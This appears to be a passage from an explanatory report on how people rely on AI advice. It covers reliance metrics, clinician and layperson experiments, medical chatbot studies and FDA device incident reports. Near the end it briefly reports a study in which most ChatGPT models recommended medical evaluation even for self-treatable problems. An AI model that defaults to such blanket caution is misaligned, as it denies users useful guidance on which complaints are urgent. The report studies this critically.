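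Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't is much less reliable. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a different sepsis alert, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within 3 hours than when they did not. Prompt treatment may have saved those patients, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have been slower with patients whose other illnesses both disguised the sepsis and made death more likely. MetroHealth avoided this problem by using an ID number to determine whose alert was visible.

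## Controlled experiments: separating wrong advice, misleading explanations and misplaced reliance

Hospital records seldom show what a doctor thought just before a sepsis alert appeared. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's advice, decide which advice will be wrong, and change an explanation while keeping the advice the same. They can therefore test whether people relied on a system too much, which field investigators mostly have to infer. Overreliance is still hard to measure, even in a laboratory.

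### Wrong advice that changed nothing

Many researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, but this can include cases where people were already wrong before they saw the advice. In an experiment reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, 358 of their 486 final answers were also wrong, and Chen and colleagues concluded that people over-relied on it. However, 264 of those 358 answers had been wrong before the AI suggested anything, and people changed only 94 from right to wrong.

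The other results, however, suggest that people relied on the AI too little. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, people switched to the right answer 200 times and did not 281 times. Over all 2,160 questions, they were right 65% of the time alone and 68% with the AI. The AI itself was right 77.5% of the time, so they would have gained almost 10 percentage points by always copying it. An investigator would tell these people to trust the AI less after looking only at the wrong advice, but more after looking only at the averages.

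*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similarly puzzling result. People who saw an AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Yet with one form of assistance, their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong was 5.3 percentage points higher than without help, though this difference could be due to chance. Many of them would presumably have got those questions wrong without help too.

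One remedy is to count only the cases in which the advice could have made a difference. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures of this kind, which Max Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

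relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

In the diabetes experiment these come to 200/481 (42%) and 109/203 (54%). Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from a final answer that matches both the advice and the person's first thought.

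These measures are still based on how each decision turned out. Suppose an AI is right in five out of six cases of a certain kind. Someone who follows it every time will accept some wrong advice, even though following it was the best choice available each time. Counting those errors as over-reliance is a form of outcome bias.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information. They treat the decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is how often people choose the AI's answer when the two differ:

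reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

Four scores then matter.

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal user who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better one.
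- The third score, Rₘ, is the best that an ideal user could do while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- B is the score the real people achieved.

People over-rely if their reliance level is above the ideal user's, and under-rely if it is below. The gap between the benchmark and their actual score has two parts, which Guo and colleagues divide by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two recommendations:

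reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. People alone get 700 right and the AI gets 800 right. They disagree on 300 cases, where the AI is right 200 times and the people 100 times, so both are right on 600 cases. In 180 of the disagreements, the AI is right 150 times. The other 120 have a visible sign, such as a blurred photograph, and the AI is right on only 50 of them.

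An ideal user follows the AI in the 180 cases and keeps the person's answer in the 120. The benchmark is this user's score, 600 + 150 + 70 = 820 right answers. The baseline is the AI's own score, 800. If real people notice no difference between the two groups and follow the AI in a random half of the disagreements, they get 600 + 100 + 50 = 750. An ideal user who had to follow the AI exactly 150 times would do so only in cases without the sign, and would get 800.

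| What people do in the 300 disagreements | Reliance level | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 0% | 700 |
| Follow the AI in a random half | 50% | 750 |
| Follow the AI in 150 of the 180 cases without the sign | 50% | 800 |
| Follow the AI in a random 60% | 60% | 760 |
| Follow the AI in all 180 cases without the sign | 60% | 820 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 800 |

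The people who choose at random are 70 answers short of the benchmark. They lose 20 of these because they follow the AI in 50% of disagreements rather than 60%, and 50 because they do not tell the two kinds of case apart. (Dividing by the possible gain of 20 turns these into losses of 1.0 and 2.5.)

Urging people to trust the AI more addresses only the first loss, and recovers less than the full 20. If they followed the AI in a random 60% of disagreements, they would get 760, a gain of only 10, because discrimination loss would increase. They could get 800 by always following the AI, but then their own judgement would add nothing, and they can reach 820 only by using the sign.

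The usual measure, the share of wrong advice a user follows, would make even the ideal user look gullible. Of the AI's 200 wrong answers, the ideal user follows 130, or 65%. These include 100 that the person also got wrong and 30 from cases where the AI was more likely than the person to be right. People who choose at random follow 75% of the wrong advice.

An investigator also has to establish what people could see on the screen before deciding which kind of loss occurred. If the sign were not visible, an ideal user would follow the AI in every disagreement and get 800. People who followed it half the time would still get 750, but the whole shortfall of 50 would be reliance loss, and the right advice would be to follow the AI more.

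### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user could barely improve on copying its answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

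Some of Lai and Tan's participants saw a heatmap explaining each prediction, and others saw how accurate the AI was overall. Both groups had a similar reliance loss, but the discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, but it is unclear how it could, since it was the same for every review. In the example above, switching from following the AI on a random half of cases to always following it leaves the reliance loss at 20 and cuts the discrimination loss from 50 to 0, although nobody has become better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Participants accepted the AI's predictions most often when they saw its accuracy, so their smaller discrimination loss may also have come from following the AI more often.

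Gagan Bansal and colleagues used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Bansal's team suspected over-reliance, because explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so a general warning to be more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem.

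The estimated size of that loss depends on how one calculates the ideal user's score. Nearly every question in such an experiment is unique, so a calculation that treats each one as its own kind of case in effect gives the ideal user the answers. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then repeated the analysis with a stricter estimate that groups similar cases together. They report that the second analysis confirmed their conclusions.

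In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away and others had to make their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Radiologists who had to write down a decision before seeing a computer's prompts might likewise follow the prompts at a better rate without getting better at choosing which ones to follow.

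### What field records lack

An investigator can rarely calculate these losses after a real failure, because the method requires knowing what each person judged before seeing the advice and what the right answer turned out to be. In Allegheny County, the records show what hotline workers decided after seeing a score, but not what they would have decided without it. The county also had to carry out an investigation to learn what it would find. The *Vincennes* case involved only one decision, too few to calculate any of these averages.

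Asking for a first answer fills one gap, but it may change how people use the advice, as the re-arrest experiment suggests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The framework assumes that people pick one of two recommendations, whereas a doctor estimating a risk can settle on a number in between. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. They concede, too, that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other, as happens in the example when reliance rises from 50% to 60%.

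### A biased model, with and without explanations

Researchers can separate a bad model from a bad display by varying the two independently, without needing each person's first answer. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians judged two cases unaided and six with an AI's ratings. For three of the six, the ratings came from a model the team had deliberately biased. One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

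About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, from the unaided level of 73%.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Replacing the standard model with the biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy by 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 points with them. Adding heatmaps changed accuracy by about 2 points with either model. Almost all of the harm therefore came from the model, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it.

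The experiment found no clear evidence that the heatmaps helped against biased advice, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. The confidence interval for their benefit runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or none of it, though full recovery looks unlikely.

Some of the heatmaps revealed the model's bias by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit, a clinician had to understand that the highlighting marked the area the model had relied on, and then recognise that this area should not have influenced the diagnosis. Someone who took the highlighting as a sign of disease would have missed the warning. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap can therefore accurately show what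 a faulty model relied on and still fail to warn the clinician, which adds an interaction failure to the technical one.

This design measures how much harm wrong advice does compared with unaided work, which Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment could not do. But the clinicians saw different patients with and without the AI, so the results can't show who abandoned a correct diagnosis. The results also can't be divided into reliance loss and discrimination loss.

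Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the second increase was not significant.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

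If people agree more with an AI that is usually right, their accuracy rises even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this pattern in an experiment when they asked 240 people whether the prices in German used-car listings were reasonable. Participants had help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

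People who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time, which is still less often than if they had always followed the AI. They accepted right advice more often than the first group (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). The fuller display had mostly made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

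The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other, in which case showing them reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, people rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without them (46.7% and 46.2%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, but participants may have treated them as independent. In a real system, agreement might well predict accuracy, and giving it some weight would then be sensible.

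The written explanations had a milder effect, raising acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% with no significant change in how often people rejected wrong advice. This made decisions more accurate overall, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone find an error.

The form of an explanation matters too. Casolin and colleagues tested 274 people and found no benefit from highlighting the features behind a prediction, showing similar examples, or doing both. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), how well explanations worked compared with the alternatives depended on the task. On one task, people who read explanations from a language model recovered from its errors least often, though the differences were not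 significant. On another, people who read explanations agreed with right predictions most often and also recovered from wrong ones most often.

Fact-checking experiments suggest that it helps to give people evidence they can check themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people over-relied on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and linked it to the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation.

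That second result shows that the explanations did no harm, but not that they helped people detect errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that people rated the explanations as helpful even though over-reliance was no lower with them. A developer who relied on user ratings would have overestimated how much the explanations helped. Still, the evidence fits the Allegheny case, where workers could compare a score with the family's records. It also gives designers a reason to show the source material alongside the model's explanation of its own output.

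Another approach is to show people where the AI has information they lack. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices alone and then revise their estimates with an AI's help. The researchers disguised two features of each house so that people could not interpret them, but one of the two AIs could use them. With that AI's prediction alone, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. It fell by 5.88 points when the display added SHAP, a standard method that shows how much each feature moved the prediction, and by 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features where the AI could add to human judgement.

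The gain is about one percentage point, in a task designed to produce it. With the other AI, which had no extra information, the highlighting reduced error by 5.31 points, less than that AI's average reduction of 5.96 points across all displays. The highlighting may therefore distract people when the AI has little to add, and Guo and colleagues say it still needs testing in real use.

### No agreed measure

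Researchers still disagree about what to count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing approaches. Ten studies judged only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer's approach, which takes the person's first answer into account. The other two measured how much the technology dominated the user's decision.

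The choice of measure can greatly change the result. When the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the simplest approach counts the case as over-reliance, Schemmer's leaves it out, and the dominance approach calls it "detrimental reliance". As a result, the simplest approach gives 358 cases of over-reliance in the diabetes experiment, while Schemmer's gives 94. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also warns that common measures do not separate reliance from mere agreement. Readers therefore need to check that over-reliance rates from two studies measure the same thing before comparing them.

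The reviewed studies also don't closely resemble professional work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used novices and 7 simulated the AI instead of building one. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people can make mistakes than of how often nurses or caseworkers will make them.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, avoided the problem of overlapping answers by asking people how much they would pay to use an AI. Their 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

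If the AI's success rate stayed the same, the chance to use it was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. That value fell by 20 cents from the best record to the worst, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This looks like the coarse trust that Lee and See described. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about their own skill.

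## Chatbots giving medical advice: locating where correct answers were lost

In a poll cited by Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026), a third of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question both supplies its input and judges its output, and a correct answer can be lost at either step. The person may leave out an important symptom, or may settle on a different illness after the chatbot names the right one.

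*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised experiment that measured both losses. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

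The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in up to two scenarios each. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Participants chose a healthcare service and named the conditions behind their choice. A response counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

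### From the model to the user's answer

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly and searched the conversations for any relevant condition the chatbots had mentioned. This gave them three measurements for each model.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
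| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, from about 95% to 69% on average, is hard to attribute to missing medical knowledge, because the same models had named the conditions when they were given the full text. The drop measures what changes when a person describes the case, but it does not show whether the person left out a symptom, the chatbot misread one, or the person asked a different question. The researchers had asked the models to name all relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, which a chatbot could answer sensibly without naming an illness.

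The second drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The loss may be larger than this difference, because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned. If that happened in 5 of every 100 conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 30 of the 69 conversations where the chatbot had suggested one.

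The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, which made the choice difficult for participants. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, they could have reached about 69% by listing every condition the chatbot mentioned, but this would not have shown that they knew which illness was likely. The researchers did not ask for an answer before the conversation, so we cannot tell how much of this drop was reliance loss and how much was discrimination loss.

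The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that no more than about 48% of the control group succeeded. People therefore did worse at this task with the chatbots than with their usual sources, even though each model could produce most of the correct answers on its own.

The models themselves were a larger source of error in choosing a healthcare service, which matters more for a patient's safety than naming conditions. On their own, they chose the right service in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The models alone therefore lost about 44 percentage points, and at least 12 more were lost when people used them. For naming conditions, the corresponding losses were about 5 points and at least 60. A more accurate model could do a good deal to improve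 the choice of service but little to improve the naming of conditions.

Bean and colleagues sum up the study on their project's website by writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". This fairly describes the models' advice on where to seek care, but it omits the paper's main finding about medical conditions, that correct answers were lost in the interaction between the model and the user.

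### A missing symptom or a missing question

To investigate the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of these 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

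The substitution test counts against blaming individual users, since more than half of those sampled had left something out. Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues rightly present this as inconsistency, but asking both participants how the headache began would also have removed the difference between their messages.

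A symptom stays out of the conversation only if the user does not mention it and the chatbot does not ask about it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference asking makes, using a research chatbot in the Fitbit app and people with real symptoms. The study randomly assigned 13,917 participants to five versions of the chatbot. The basic version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information.

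All four versions beat the basic one, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. Versions that chose their own questions scored 72%, and versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn scored 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could therefore already conduct a useful interview but did not do so by default.

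This is good evidence that designers can prevent much of the first loss, though the size of the gain is less certain. Only 1,228 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled reported a diagnosis. If the longer interviews led people with vague complaints to drop out, some of the improvement would come from their absence. The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so it provides no evidence about the second loss.

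Newer chatbots still tend to give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios that open with a vague or harmless-sounding complaint. They ran these in July 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of scenario and model, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none did. Since they changed only the instruction, the difference can't be due to the models' knowledge.

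However, the instruction to ask questions first did not guarantee the right question. In one scenario, the patient suspects food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped insulin, which can be fatal. Without the instruction, none of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines, and with it, only one did. The researchers ran each combination once and wrote the scenarios to expose this problem, so the counts do not show how often it happens to real patients.

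*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of a Google prototype, suggests that chatbots can ask clarifying questions without annoying users. The prototype's first reply contained a clarifying question in 87.7% of conversations, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary chatbot, and users were more satisfied with the prototype, including with how efficiently it got them an answer.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

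Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the scores of people who had used it. The models' exam scores were almost always higher than the users' scores and did not predict which scenarios users would do badly on. In several cases, users scored below 20% with a model that had scored above 80% on the exam questions.

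Exam questions don't test either of the steps at which answers were lost. The question writer has already selected the relevant facts, so the model never has to ask for them, and no one has to understand its reply. The lack of correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had 6, so each question changed the exam score by 17 percentage points. But this noise can't explain why users did so much worse than the models overall.

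Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people in testing the chatbots. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three chatbots in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right service or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

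The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult when choosing a service. They showed no relationship with people's difficulty in naming conditions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. A likely reason is that a model playing a patient clearly reports the symptoms it has just read, in much the same way each time. Real participants forgot details, asked leading questions such as whether stress could be the cause, or judged the advice by how confident it sounded. One deliberately withheld information to check the chatbot's answer.

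Exam formats can also create errors. A widely reported study of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The figure comes from 64 answers to variants of four cases. The researchers required the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the four cases to six newer models.

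In the original format, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when they kept the patient's words and required the models to answer with a letter. All the free-text answers counted as errors had recommended care the same day, which the scorers classed as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". Many of these answers also included advice to go to hospital if a certain check or symptom was positive, but the test allowed only one reply, so the models couldn't follow up.

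The format can also shift results in the opposite direction. On another asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Someone who saw only the letters would conclude that the model's knowledge had a dangerous gap. Still, same-day care may be too slow for a severe asthma attack, so some of the free-text errors could be real. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers classified it.

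### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Participants in the Bean study used the models between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. Greater medical knowledge alone could recover few of the lost conditions, because the old models already named 95% of the conditions. Newer chatbots would have to be better at getting information from users and giving clear answers.

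Some chatbots can get the information from patients when developers set them up to do so. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interviewed 100 patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. The final diagnosis was on its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. That suggests a much smaller first loss than in the Bean study, but the comparison is rough because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, patients described their own symptoms instead of playing a role, and no group used an ordinary chatbot. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected any errors afterwards, so the study did not test what patients would have decided alone.

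There is less evidence about the second loss, and it is not encouraging. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors' ratings clearly separated better chatbots from worse ones, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors considered them more complete and accurate. The result is weak because there were only ten lay raters, but it fits the Bean study, where participants struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions.

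HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study of the advice many ChatGPT models gave on where to seek care. Most models recommended a medical evaluation every time, even for problems that people could treat at home. A few, including GPT-5, sometimes recommended self-care. Marvin Kopka, one of the researchers, concluded that newer models do not automatically give better answers to the questions that matter to patients. Recommending an evaluation every time would prevent some missed emergencies, but it would not help users tell which complaints are urgent.

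These studies show that a chatbot can lose fewer correct answers at the first stage if it asks questions. They don't show how many newer chatbots still lose at the second stage, because none of the studies follows a correct answer from a current model to a layperson's decision.

### Doctors and students with a chatbot

Medical training might help people recognise a correct suggestion. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The choice of cases could also explain the contrast with the Bean study. None of the unaided students correctly diagnosed one rare disease, so they had much to gain from a model's help, whereas Bean and colleagues chose common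 conditions that people could find on a health website.

Trained users can still accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers and citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

The best evidence from routine care comes from a trial in Kenya, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial included 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the notes as the officer typed and offered advice automatically, so nobody had to compose a question, but it could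 use only what the officer had written down.

Among roughly 9,300 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Because about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, better decisions could do little to change the main result.

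The trial also examined whether officers followed the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Good judgement therefore does not explain the low rate of full adherence well, although it could explain a low response rate to the Epic sepsis alert, because most of those alerts were false.

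The figures do not show why officers did not act on the advice, and some may have had reasons they did not record in the notes. The figures also cover only visits with a red alert, when the tool's advice differed most from what the officer had written. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and, according to Agweyu and colleagues, linked a nearly identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Officers evidently used some of the advice, but much of the good advice still does not reach the patient, even when the user has clinical training and the tool reads the notes itself.

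## Device incident reports to the US regulator: what the counts of causes can show

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers could read both the tool's warning and the officer's notes. After a failure with an ordinary medical device, outsiders often have only a short report, usually written by the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives several hundred thousand such reports a year and publishes them in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Researchers have used MAUDE to count how often failures of AI devices are caused by the technology and how often by the people using it. The counts cover real failures of many products, but they depend heavily on which events companies report and how they describe them.

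### Who has to report

The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page explains that manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a harmless malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors, patients and others can report voluntarily.

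The reporting rule is looser for user errors than for malfunctions. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, quotes FDA guidance that a manufacturer need not report an event caused solely by user error if nobody died or was seriously injured. A company may therefore have to report a scanner that stopped without hurting anyone, but can record a user's harmless mistake only in its own files.

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a database for all the products it regulates, and planned to move the device reports to it in May 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system makes reports easier to search and compare but does not change which events companies must report. Any bias in what companies report will therefore remain in the new database.

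### 266 events

In 2023, David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia published the first systematic analysis of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. They found 266 events involving 25 devices, reported between January 2015 and October 2021. Two researchers independently read each report and classified it as mainly a device problem or a use problem. They then assigned it one more specific cause, and a third researcher helped to settle disagreements. Device problems correspond roughly to technical faults. Use problems included wrong settings, badly positioned patients and using a device for an unintended purpose.

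The team classed 248 events (93%) as device problems and 18 (7%) as use problems. The main contributor in 218 events (82%) was the data going into the device. Patients came to harm in 33 of the device problems and 10 of the use problems, so the relative risk of harm was

(10 / 18) / (33 / 248) = 55.6% / 13.3% = 4.2,

with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7. It would be easy to conclude that bad data causes most failures of medical AI, and that use errors are rare but especially dangerous. The reports do not establish either claim.

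### What "data input" meant

In 203 of the 218 data-input events, the device captured no data. Most of these were mechanical failures, such as X-ray arms that moved by themselves and parts that broke or overheated. The device captured faulty data, such as an image with a section cut off, in only 15 events, fewer than the 25 that involved errors by the algorithm itself. A hospital that audited its patient records because 82% of events were classed as data problems would be addressing a problem the reports barely mention.

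Use problems make up 7% of all the events, but some events, such as a scanner failing to start, do not involve bad advice. If we count only the 15 events with faulty data, the 25 algorithm errors and the 18 use problems, the share of use problems rises to 31%. This count is rough, since users may have noticed some of the faulty images at once, but the percentage clearly depends on what one counts as a failure of decision support.

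One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, which largely explains the figure of 93%. Use problems could make up as much as 22% of the other 82 events. However, the machine does not explain the harm ratio. It accounted for 26 of the 43 harmful events, and one of these seems to be a use problem, because someone entered data incorrectly and biopsy markers ended up in the wrong place. If that was the machine's only use problem, the ratio without its reports is between 4 and 5.

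### How selective reporting could produce the ratio

If use problems were as likely to harm patients as device problems, at 13.3%, the 10 harmful use problems would come from about 75 use problems in total, of which 65 did no harm. The database would contain the same counts it does now if companies reported all 10 harmful use problems but only 8 of the 65 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
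|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems that happened (hypothetical) | 10 | 65 | 13% |
| Use problems in the database | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Device problems in the database | 33 | 215 | 13% |

A reporting rate of about one in eight is believable when the rules let companies leave such events out. Companies and hospitals probably fail to report some device problems too, but this would cancel the effect only if they left out harmless ones just as often. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among the reports received, not for missing reports.

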